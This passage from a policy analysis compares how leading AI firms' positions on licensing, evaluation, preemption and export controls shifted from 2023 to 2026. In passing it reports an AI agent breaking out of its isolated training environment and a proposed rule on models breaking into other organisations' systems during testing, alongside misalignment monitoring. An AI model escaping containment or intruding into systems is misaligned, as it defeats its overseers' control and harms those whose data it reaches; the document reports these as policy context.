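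The third document of 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, came from individuals at several firms. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues published it in July, and its two dozen authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers. The paper proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. For enforcement, it considered letting a supervisor penalise violations, or requiring a licence to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them. It also acknowledged that such rules could slow innovation and that the regulated companies might capture the regulator.

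The paper is weak evidence about company policy, because it stated that authorship did not imply an employer's endorsement or even an author's agreement with every claim. It does show that people at three of the leading firms were working out the details of licensing in the same summer that their executives were discussing it publicly.

### Disclosure and voluntary cooperation in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic published *The Case for Targeted Regulation* at the end of October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It warned that governments had about eighteen months to act before the chance to prevent serious harm began to shrink. As evidence of how fast AI was improving, it cited a test of real programming problems on which the best score had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year.

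Anthropic proposed that developers be required to publish their risk evaluations, along with a policy explaining which dangerous abilities they tested for and what they would do if they found them. It also wanted the government to have some way to check that these statements were true, and the law to give companies a reason to write good policies. Anthropic preferred a federal law but accepted that states might have to act first if Congress was too slow.

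In July 2025, days after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, Anthropic proposed a transparency framework. It suggested exempting smaller firms, for example those with less than about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. The largest developers would publish a safety framework and a summary of the tests on each new model, and the law would forbid them to lie about their compliance. Anthropic wrote that federal, state or international authorities could use the design, so the proposal did not depend on federal preemption of state laws.

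Anthropic, too, was now asking for weaker regulation than it had in 2023. In July of that year Amodei had told the Senate that powerful new models should have to pass safety tests before release. The 2025 framework required only reporting, so a developer could publish an alarming test result and start selling the model the same day. One can defend this as a first step, since Anthropic argued that safety testing was too immature for rigid standards, and Amodei had said much the same about the science in 2023. But at that time he had still asked for tests that models would have to pass.

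OpenAI moved further with its *Economic Blueprint* of January 2025, which was mainly about winning investment, energy and chips for American AI. The *Blueprint* estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to go into AI projects and predicted that the money would go to projects backed by China if the United States did not attract it. On safety, it proposed that developers work voluntarily with the federal government to define evaluations, test models and exchange information about threats, with no agency enforcing the arrangement. OpenAI explicitly asked the White House for preemption two months later.

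### OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, Altman was in Washington in the first week of June 2026 asking lawmakers for more money for testing at the Commerce Department, and for scientists there who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also asked them to reject any requirement for federal approval before a model's release. Stanciuc attributed this to unnamed people familiar with Altman's message, but OpenAI had put the same position in writing that week.

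OpenAI's framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, is dated 2 June. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised its dependence on CAISI's staff and tools. The institute also noted the crowded timing, as Trump had signed his order on voluntary testing the day before, and Obernolte and Trahan published their draft bill the same week.

OpenAI asked for much more regulation than it had in 2025. It wanted federal law to require developers to:

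- evaluate models for severe risks, among them cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and explain why any remaining risk was acceptable
- publish safety frameworks and reports
- hire an independent auditor every year
- report critical safety incidents
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- protect whistleblowers

The law would punish firms that failed to comply, and OpenAI opposed any blanket protection from liability for severe harm. In return, Congress would preempt state laws aimed at the same frontier risks. States would keep their powers over matters such as children's safety, electricity and the environment. The proposal would replace the preempted state laws with a federal standard, while the moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have blocked state laws without replacing them.

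OpenAI gave national security and public safety as its main reasons. It particularly emphasized recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of its own successors, and wrote that early signs of this were already visible. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz gave the company some credit for admitting this but did not think it had been frank about the full scope of the problem.

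The most demanding part of the plan was a compulsory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. OpenAI wanted Congress first to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, money, staff and access to classified computers, and to make evaluation mandatory only when CAISI could do it well. OpenAI named no date. The law would set thresholds for when to repeat an evaluation, so a developer would not necessarily need a new one each time it updated a model.

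Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI's role would be to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". A missed deadline would not delay a release, and the company would still decide whether to release a model even if a completed evaluation had terrible results.

The evaluation would still have some force. A developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If it released a model without a safeguard CAISI had recommended, and someone then used the model to cause a disaster, the victims' lawyers would have a public record that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that avoided testing would lose government customers. A company that was confident or desperate enough could still choose to accept these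 consequences.

### Government control of releases in summer 2026

The government soon took more control than OpenAI had proposed. Trump's June order asked companies to provide models for testing up to 30 days before full release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technology may go abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October a Lawfare article described the outcome in its title, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

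"Licensing" describes OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. Anthropic had already released its models, so the order against it worked like a suspension. OpenAI held off on a full release at the government's request, which is closer to waiting for approval, although a request is not a legal prohibition. Neither firm went through anything like the procedure in Microsoft's 2023 paper, in which the government would first define which models were covered and what a developer had to do to qualify. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

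These events make OpenAI's motives harder to interpret. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked for more regulation than it had sought in 2025, but of a milder and more predictable kind than what the Commerce Department did ten days later. A firm that expects the government to intervene anyway has good reason to want a statute with deadlines and an evaluator that can only make recommendations. OpenAI wrote the blueprint before the order against Anthropic, so it could not have been responding to that order, but it kept the blueprint as the basis of its policy afterwards.

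The same events also make CAISI's proposed role riskier than its limited powers suggest. CAISI could not block a model itself, but it could give its findings to Commerce Department colleagues who had just used export controls to withdraw two models. OpenAI did not propose limiting the department's power to do this, and its blueprint called for stronger export controls on chips.

### What OpenAI meant by a "gate"

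Altman met lawmakers again on 29 July and told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave a fuller statement on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He called for mandatory national regulation based on a model's capabilities and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He said the rules should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups and researchers working far from the frontier.

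Lehane referred readers to the June blueprint for the main design but added some duties. He said developers should have to monitor their models for misalignment, which he defined as pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries, and show that they had effective safeguards. If a model broke into another organisation's systems during development or testing and accessed or damaged protected data, the developer should have to notify the victim promptly in writing. Until Congress passed a law, he wanted states to keep legislating under the strategy OpenAI calls reverse federalism.

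Press coverage made the proposal sound closer to licensing. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's requests to Congress. Such a gate could easily mean that a company can't release a model until an official approves it.

Lehane used the word once, in a paragraph about OpenAI's own safety work. He wrote that the company had introduced "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" for its Astra model. OpenAI imposed this check on itself, ran it and judged the result. The check came before more of OpenAI's own staff and systems could use the model, not before public release. Lehane did not ask Congress to require it of anyone. His closest legislative request was for a duty to show that safeguards work, but he did not specify who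 would have to be satisfied or what would happen to a model if they were not.

Some of his other statements were more compatible with a government power to block models. He wanted governments to establish shared "safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop, and wrote that developers should slow down if they could not otherwise meet some of them. A government could enforce such a bar by forbidding a company to continue development. Lehane also promised to support serious bills even if OpenAI would have designed them differently, and these might include a bill with a power to block models. But he did not propose such a power himself, and he deferred on the federal framework to the June blueprint, which rejects giving that power to CAISI.

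Lehane's reasons were almost the opposite of those Altman had given the Senate in 2025. He argued that being ahead in technology would matter little if people did not trust AI enough to use it, so strong safeguards would help the United States lead. Smith had made a version of this argument in 2025 while recommending a light approach to regulation. Stanciuc was more suspicious, observing that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

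### Limits on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman returned to the subject of their 2023 essay. They argued that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, and that this was a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

They proposed two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and passing each successive capability threshold should require a demonstration "that sufficient safeguards are in place". *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes both in full. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold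 would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

To measure progress towards a threshold, OpenAI favoured perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model reads N words and gives the word that actually comes next a probability of pᵢ each time, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

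Perplexity is one possible answer to the problem Microsoft had raised in 2023, since it measures the finished model instead of the computation that went into it. But the score depends on the text, so a legal threshold would require a common text that no developer had used in training. The scores OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) were measured on its own code, which other laboratories do not have. OpenAI described perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ, but IQ is a poor guide to how dangerous a person is, and a perplexity score does not show whether a model can help to make a weapon or deceive the people monitoring it.

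Altman and Brockman's best argument for common rules was competition. An AI agent had broken out of its isolated training environment in September, as Constantin reported, and OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in response. The two men wrote that the company had lost ground to its rivals as a result. A rule binding every laboratory would let a careful one stop without falling behind, although a rule agreed only among American firms would not stop Chinese ones.

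Constantin noted that the proposal set no first limit, named no one to check compliance and specified no consequence for breaking the rules. Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, thought it amounted to "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the second principle, which requires a developer to demonstrate safety before going further. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is the defining feature of a licence. It also applies before the developer builds a more capable model, so in that respect it is stricter than any check at release. But its strictness depends on who judges the demonstration, and if the developer does, the proposal is a voluntary commitment.

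### Was 2026 a return to licensing?

OpenAI's texts from 2026 do not give anyone the power to block a release. They can be set against the strongest of Altman's 2023 proposals, his answer to Senator Kennedy:

| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Who would judge | Could the judge stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman to Kennedy, May 2023 | Hold a licence and pass set tests | A new agency, with independent auditors | Yes, by withholding or withdrawing the licence |
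| Blueprint, June 2026 | Undergo evaluation and publish its response | CAISI | No |
| Lehane's post, September 2026 | Monitor for misalignment and show that safeguards work | Not named | Not stated |
| Altman and Brockman's essay, November 2026 | Show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold | Not named | Not stated |

The 2026 programme was nevertheless a large change from 2025, when Altman would commit only to "some policy" with a light touch. OpenAI now supported compulsory evaluation, annual audits and penalties. It had returned to the subject of its 2023 proposals but stopped one step short of licensing, their central mechanism. Altman's position on the approval of individual models was the same in June 2026 as when he testified before Cruz.

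OpenAI's written testimony in 2023 allowed registration as an alternative to licensing, which supports the view that its aim was serious testing of powerful models rather than licensing itself. By that standard, the June blueprint is more detailed and in some ways more demanding. But the two plans differ in the case for which licensing exists, where a test finds something alarming and the company wants to go ahead anyway. In 2023 Altman told Kennedy that an agency should be able to take the licence away, whereas in 2026 OpenAI wanted the agency to publish its concerns and leave the decision to the company.

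### Anthropic's draft bill and the power to block a model

Amodei went further than OpenAI in public that June, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and similar steps were no longer enough. He wrote that frontier models should have to be tested and audited, as aircraft are, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that failed to meet high safety standards. This proposal was stronger than Anthropic's transparency framework of the previous year and close to what Amodei had told the Senate in 2023.

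Anthropic was less bold in private than in public. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the firm had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would provide for outside evaluators but would not require them to hold a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

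The court test is the most important difference from Amodei's essay. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before an airline can carry passengers, whereas under Anthropic's bill the government would have to satisfy a judge. The word "imminent" could make that hard. If an evaluator found that a model gives expert help with making a pathogen, but nobody had evidence of a person planning to make one, the danger might be catastrophic without being imminent. The model could then stay on sale until the evidence improved or an attack took place.

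Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model first and defend the decision at a hearing afterwards. This matters most in an emergency, when a few weeks of argument may be too long. The Act would also require private verifiers to be licensed. Anthropic's bill has no such requirement, so a developer could look for a lenient evaluator, as companies have sometimes looked for lenient accountants.

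There are reasonable arguments for involving a judge. In June the Commerce Department had kept Anthropic's best models off the market for nearly three weeks, and a court would have made officials produce evidence. Officials could also use a power to block models for political ends, which Anthropic had more reason than most firms to worry about. But these arguments don't explain why the court should require proof of imminent catastrophe, when a lower standard would still have guarded against misuse of the power.

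Anthropic replied to critics that the wording of its proposed override of state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. This may be true, since the scope of a preemption clause is hard to define, as the argument over the word "development" in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft showed. But a company that had asked for more than it wanted to defend in public would say the same thing. Either way, Anthropic was now proposing to displace some state laws, whereas it had offered its 2025 framework to both states and Congress.

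Six weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei published a broader programme, on the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay. In September he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for federal legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful systems first.

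The speed limit is the most novel of these ideas. A developer would have to wait for a fixed period before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. This is not a licence, because nobody would have to approve the model when the period ended, but unlike an evaluation that ends in a recommendation, the wait would be binding. The rule would also cover the use of models inside the company, which a check on public release does not.

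Anthropic began applying a version of Amodei's proposal to itself. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own. A firm that waits alone loses time to its rivals, which is a fair reason for the gap.

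## Answers to federal consultations in 2023 and 2025

Two federal consultations allow a fair comparison of the companies' positions, because in each one the companies answered the same request in writing by the same deadline. Their policy papers are harder to compare because each company chooses when to publish and on what subjects.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, ran the 2023 consultation. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) asked which measures would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems were legal, effective, ethical and safe. NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 comments. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what the new administration's AI Action Plan should contain. NITRD, the federal office that collected the answers, has posted 10,068 of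 them on its website.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic answered both requests. Meta answered the second. Its closest earlier filing is a March 2024 reply to a different NTIA consultation, on models whose weights anyone can download.

### Licensing in the 2023 comments

OpenAI filed its comment on 12 June 2023, four weeks after Altman's first Senate hearing. Most of it described the company's existing practices, such as publishing a document about the risks of each new system. But its final section supported "registration and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. Altman's written testimony had offered senators licensing or registration. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) had "and" in place of "or", and gave the two instruments different jobs:

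- Registration would apply to training runs that a developer expected to produce a highly capable model, so that officials could see what was coming and design rules in time.
- A licence would apply to creating a model "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". The holder might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security and safeguards.
- Suppliers of computing power might need a licence too, which would help the government to enforce the other rules.

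The threshold for a licence would have moved over time. If regulators had judged GPT-4 safe, a rival could have built an equally capable model without a licence, while OpenAI would have needed one for GPT-4's successor. Such a threshold does not go out of date as a fixed amount of computation does, but somebody has to predict a model's abilities before it exists, and OpenAI named no agency to do so. OpenAI also worded the proposal cautiously. It said developers "could be required" to obtain a licence, and the phrase "future generations" excluded the models it was already selling.

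Microsoft's letter made six recommendations, including licensing requirements for foundation models (large general models on which other products run) and for infrastructure providers, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*. The following month, Microsoft (2023) promised in a list of voluntary commitments to support "a licensing regime" for the development and deployment of highly capable models.

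Anthropic did not ask for licensing, but Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) contained more duties than OpenAI's. Developers would have to:

- register large training runs confidentially with their home government before starting, with 10²⁶ operations as a plausible cutoff for the time being
- disclose how they evaluated their models and what they found, though not always to the public
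- let outside experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, known as red teaming, before releasing it
- halt deployment and notify regulators if a model crossed a risk threshold and its safeguards were insufficient

Some of these duties could not have taken effect at once. Anthropic wanted good outside testers to be available before red teaming became compulsory, because almost everyone with the necessary skills worked for an AI company. The risk threshold did not exist yet either. For models that crossed it, Anthropic recommended determining appropriate safeguards "before allowing deployment", which suggests that someone other than the developer would have to approve releases, but only for dangerous models. Amodei made a similar request to the Senate a few weeks later.

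Google opposed a central AI regulator from the start. It preferred a "hub-and-spoke" system in which NIST would advise the agencies that already oversee each industry, "rather than a 'Department of AI'", as quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023). For example, a banking regulator would oversee AI in lending, and a health regulator would oversee AI in hospitals. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* pointed out that NIST lacks enforcement powers, though under Google's plan the industry regulators would handle enforcement.

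Google did accept some duties, suggesting that businesses using AI for high-risk purposes should document their systems and undergo independent risk assessments, according to Torres in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*. These duties would fall mainly on the businesses using a model, whereas OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all proposed duties for the companies that develop it.

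Meta's 2024 reply was even further from a request for licensing. According to The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*, the company argued that developers should decide for themselves how openly to release a model, and that restricting open release would let other countries take the lead. Meta (2024) added that US government agencies were already building tools on its Llama 2 model. Licensing would have suited Meta's business especially badly, because a regulator that withdraws a licence cannot recall weights people have already downloaded.

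Google and Meta therefore had no licensing proposal to abandon in 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft had proposed licensing, and Anthropic had proposed a list of compulsory safety measures.

### OpenAI's offer in 2025

OpenAI's submission of 13 March 2025, which Lehane (2025) signed, opened its proposals with a section titled "Preemption". It suggested that companies voluntarily give the federal government access to their models and knowledge in return for relief from state regulation. OpenAI said that states had introduced 781 AI bills "and counting" that year.

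For a company that took part, the arrangement would have worked roughly as follows:

1. The company volunteers through a single "front door" at the Commerce Department, which works with the White House's AI czar. OpenAI suggested that a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute might do the job.
2. The government learns about the model's risks and abilities, partly by testing on the secure premises of federal agencies, and compares American models with foreign ones.
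3. Officials give the company classified intelligence about threats and tools to reduce national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also protect the information it shares and make it easier for it to win government contracts.
4. The company receives protection from liability, including preemption of state rules "that focus on frontier model security". OpenAI's example was California's SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed.

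Preemption normally displaces a state law for everyone, but OpenAI proposed it for "participating companies". Read literally, the proposal would have left a state's frontier law in force for any developer that stayed out, giving developers a strong reason to join the voluntary programme. OpenAI did not explain in its submission what a company had to do to keep its protection, or whether leaving after a year would end it. The proposal also gave officials no power over a model that did badly in their tests.

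It was also unclear how much relief the preemption clause would provide. OpenAI complained about all 781 bills, but the clause covered only rules on frontier model security. A bill about AI in hiring, for example, would count toward the 781 but fall outside the clause.

The government would have gained little from the trade that it did not already have. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that most of the leading firms, including OpenAI, had already agreed to similar testing voluntarily under Biden. The relief from state law would have been new, but the White House had no power to grant it. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its description of the front door that preemption needs an act of Congress. The Commerce Department could have started testing models within weeks, while the companies' relief would have depended on Congress,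 which had struggled to pass any AI law, as TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* noted.

The footnote also qualifies Meyer's summary that OpenAI did not want federal legislation. OpenAI needed a federal statute to displace state law, but did not ask for it to impose any duties on developers. In 2023 the company had treated testing as a possible condition of permission to build a model, but by 2025 it was offering testing to the government as a favour and expected something in return.

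### State law in the other submissions

Google also wanted preemption but did not make it conditional on companies' cooperation. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the administration to support federal legislation that would replace "a chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development" with a national framework focused on national security. The Commerce Department and NIST would create voluntary evaluations for major risks. A developer that refused every evaluation would apparently be as free from state law as one that cooperated, so OpenAI's version gave companies a stronger reason to take part.

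Google also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models, and that the US government should oppose disclosure rules that expose trade secrets. It wrote that governments "should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. That sentence is from a passage about foreign regulation, but its wording does not exclude the US, and a licence to train a model is a checkpoint. Google's position on uses of AI had barely changed since 2023. It still preferred rules for particular applications, built on each industry's existing rules.

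Others in the industry also wanted limits on state AI laws. IBM, which had opposed licensing at Altman's first hearing, asked the administration to work with Congress on preemption, according to Axios (2025). TechNet, a technology lobbying group, wanted a moratorium on state laws about the development of frontier models "until national standards are adopted". The moratorium Congress considered soon afterwards had no such condition.

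According to the summary in PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation. This is the patchwork argument, but PYMNTS reported explicit requests for preemption only from Uber and JPMorgan Chase, not from Meta.

Anthropic (2025) did not mention preemption of state law. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and to have NIST develop national security tests for powerful models. Meyer noted that Trump's mass firings had hit both bodies hard, so this request went against what the administration was doing. Anthropic also wrote that developers "should be required" to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Neither OpenAI nor Google proposed compulsory testing, even on that condition.

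Anthropic, however, asked for much less in 2025 than in its 2023 comment. It no longer called for compulsory registration of training runs or compulsory red teaming before release. Instead of asking for a law requiring companies to disclose their evaluations, as it had in 2023, it asked the administration to find ways to "encourage" them to share more. When the White House published the finished plan, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for safety testing and still called for transparency standards.

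Microsoft's change is the hardest to assess. Axios and PYMNTS summarised its submission, together listing investment in electricity and data centres, worker training, access to public data, laws against AI fraud and support for NIST. Neither mentioned licensing or preemption, but the summaries may have been incomplete, and Microsoft could have left licensing out of its submission without abandoning the idea. Smith's objection to "pre-approval requirements" in the Senate that May is therefore much better evidence that Microsoft had changed its position.

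Microsoft still wanted the government to require approval for chip exports. According to Meyer, Smith asked in a post for more resources to enforce a rule that the most advanced chips could be exported only to data centres that the US government had certified as secure. Anthropic asked for a lower limit on the number of chips that buyers could order without an export licence under the same rules. The limit for buyers in most countries was 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million. In 2025, both companies were more willing to ask for permits for chips than for models.

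The table below compares the filings. "None reported" means that press accounts of a filing mention nothing on the point.

| Firm and year | Instrument requested | Regulator preferred | State law | Use of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Registration and licensing of future top models | None named | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Voluntary testing | Commerce Department | Preempt frontier security rules for participants | Main argument throughout |
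| Microsoft, 2023 | Licensing of foundation models and infrastructure | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Laws against AI fraud | None reported, but support for NIST | None reported | Chip smuggling, in Smith's post |
| Google, 2023 | Risk-based rules for high-risk uses | Industry regulators advised by NIST | None reported | None reported |
| Google, 2025 | Voluntary evaluations and existing industry rules | Commerce Department, NIST and industry regulators | Preempt laws on frontier models | Patents only |
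| Anthropic, 2023 | Registration, disclosure and red teaming before release | Home government, with a role for NIST | None reported | Fear that leaks could speed up a race between hostile states |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Government testing, compulsory if evidence shows critical risk | AI Safety Institute and NIST | Not mentioned | Reason for chip controls and testing |
| Meta, 2024 | Freedom to release open models | None reported | None reported | Other countries would take the lead |
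| Meta, 2025 | Freedom to release open models | None reported | Warning about fragmented rules | Reason to protect open models |

### How the companies used China

OpenAI's two filings differ as much in vocabulary as in their proposals. The counts below cover the full text of each, including headings, footnotes and compound words but not web addresses, and combine related forms such as "license" and "licensure". Because the 2025 filing has about 40,300 characters and the 2023 filing about 15,000, the figures in brackets give the rate per 10,000 characters.

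| Words | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| risk | 17 (11.3) | 14 (3.5) |
| safety | 9 (6.0) | 3 (0.7) |
| license | 8 (5.3) | 2 (0.5) |
| preempt | 0 | 3 (0.7) |
| China, Chinese, PRC, CCP | 0 | 36 (8.9) |

PRC and CCP stand for the People's Republic of China and the Chinese Communist Party. China was somewhat less prominent in the 2025 submission than risk had been in 2023, but more prominent than safety had been. The meanings of "license" and "risk" also changed. In 2025, both uses of "license" concern exports, and six of the 14 uses of "risk" are about the theft or diversion of American technology. "Safety" appears three times in the 2025 submission, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a passage about standards and regulators abroad. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that it appeared only once.

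By the same method, Anthropic's 2025 submission contains the four China words six times (2.0 per 10,000 characters) and Google's contains them twice (0.6), both in a passage about patents. These figures understate Anthropic's interest in the subject, since much of its submission is about keeping chips and model weights from unnamed "adversaries". Google referred only to a "global AI competition".

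It is also hard to tell from word counts what a company is using an argument to support. DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model, in January 2025, and three American companies used it to support different requests. OpenAI treated R1 as a sign that the American lead was narrowing. It argued that state laws gave China an advantage because states could enforce them more easily against American firms, and that without a right to train on copyrighted work "the race for AI is effectively over". Meta, in the passages that Platformer quoted, argued that export controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious, and concluded that the government needed to be able to quickly test any new model, foreign or American.

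Meta had made a similar argument in its 2024 reply, before DeepSeek became famous. OpenAI had not made it in this kind of filing before. Platformer wrote that both companies were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had already been lobbying for. That is a fair description of Meta's defence of open models, but in 2023 OpenAI had asked the NTIA for licensing and had not mentioned state laws.

### Different readers

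The main weakness of the comparison is that the government asked different questions in the two years. In 2023 the Biden administration asked about accountability and explicitly included regulation among the possible answers. The administration that issued the 2025 request had already announced its goals. According to NITRD, the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. A call for licensing would have contradicted the purpose of the consultation.

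The companies wrote their letters to appeal to the Trump administration. OpenAI opened with a quotation from one of Trump's executive orders, Google borrowed Vice President JD Vance's phrase about catching lightning in a bottle, and Anthropic commended the president's efforts on energy. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, said the company had presented its worries about AI safety as matters of national security, and compared this to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter.

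But the administration a company was writing to cannot fully explain its requests, because firms writing to the same officials asked for different things. In 2023 Google opposed creating a new AI agency, although the administration was open to regulation. In 2025 Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, which the government was cutting. Companies could evidently disagree with an administration, at least politely, on issues they cared enough about.

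The 2023 request also gave companies a chance to complain about regulation. One question, which Anthropic's comment reproduces, was whether any accountability measures would "unduly impact AI innovation and the competitiveness of U.S. developers". OpenAI could have raised Chinese competition in response, but it wrote only that the government should define new rules carefully enough to preserve fair competition and innovation.

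The companies' silence about state law in 2023 is weaker evidence of a later change in position, because no state had passed a comprehensive AI law by then and there was little for federal law to preempt. When Anthropic warned that year about "a patchwork of competing certifications", it meant rules that differed between countries. By March 2025, Colorado had passed a comprehensive law and hundreds of state bills were pending, which gave every developer a new reason to want a single national rule.

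Concern about 50 sets of state rules explains why OpenAI asked for preemption, but not why it dropped licensing. Congress could license frontier models and override state laws on them in the same statute, and a company with that concern would still have benefited. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 combined preemption with federal duties, though still without licensing. The Trump administration had become more interested in testing by then, so OpenAI's audience may have influenced that document too.

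## Positions on European and state bills

A company's position on a bill usually shows what it wants better than a speech does. A bill sets out specific duties, which the company has to accept or reject while legislators or a governor can still act on its advice. When Altman described his proposed licensing agency to Senator Kennedy in 2023, Congress was not about to vote on one. The European Union and California, however, were writing laws that would bind his company if they passed.

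### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal would ban a few uses of AI, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses in areas such as employment and education, and leave most other AI alone. General-purpose models fitted this design badly, because the same model can write a poem or sort job applications. Legislators had to decide how to divide the duties between the developer of a model and the business that put it to a high-risk use.

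OpenAI wanted most of it to fall on the business. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents from freedom-of-information requests to show what the company had asked for. Three employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September OpenAI sent them a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote of its best-known language model at the time, though it accepted that customers might use the model in high-risk ways. The paper also asked officials to:

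- drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work
- exempt minor uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting a job description or exam questions for a person to edit
- let developers update a model quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment

The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Instead, it gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported this separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties network. Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same thing, so the outcome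 can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

Perrigo's article appeared while Altman was touring world capitals to call for global regulation, and it made the company look hypocritical. But OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before Altman's first Senate hearing and two months before it released ChatGPT. It could consistently have believed that GPT-3 needed no special rules and that much more capable successors needed a licence. Altman's own behaviour is harder to defend. In May 2023, the same month he proposed licensing to the Senate, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

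The white paper also shows that OpenAI disliked waiting for officials even before it supported licensing. The company's request about safety updates was a narrower version of the complaint Altman made to the Senate in 2025.

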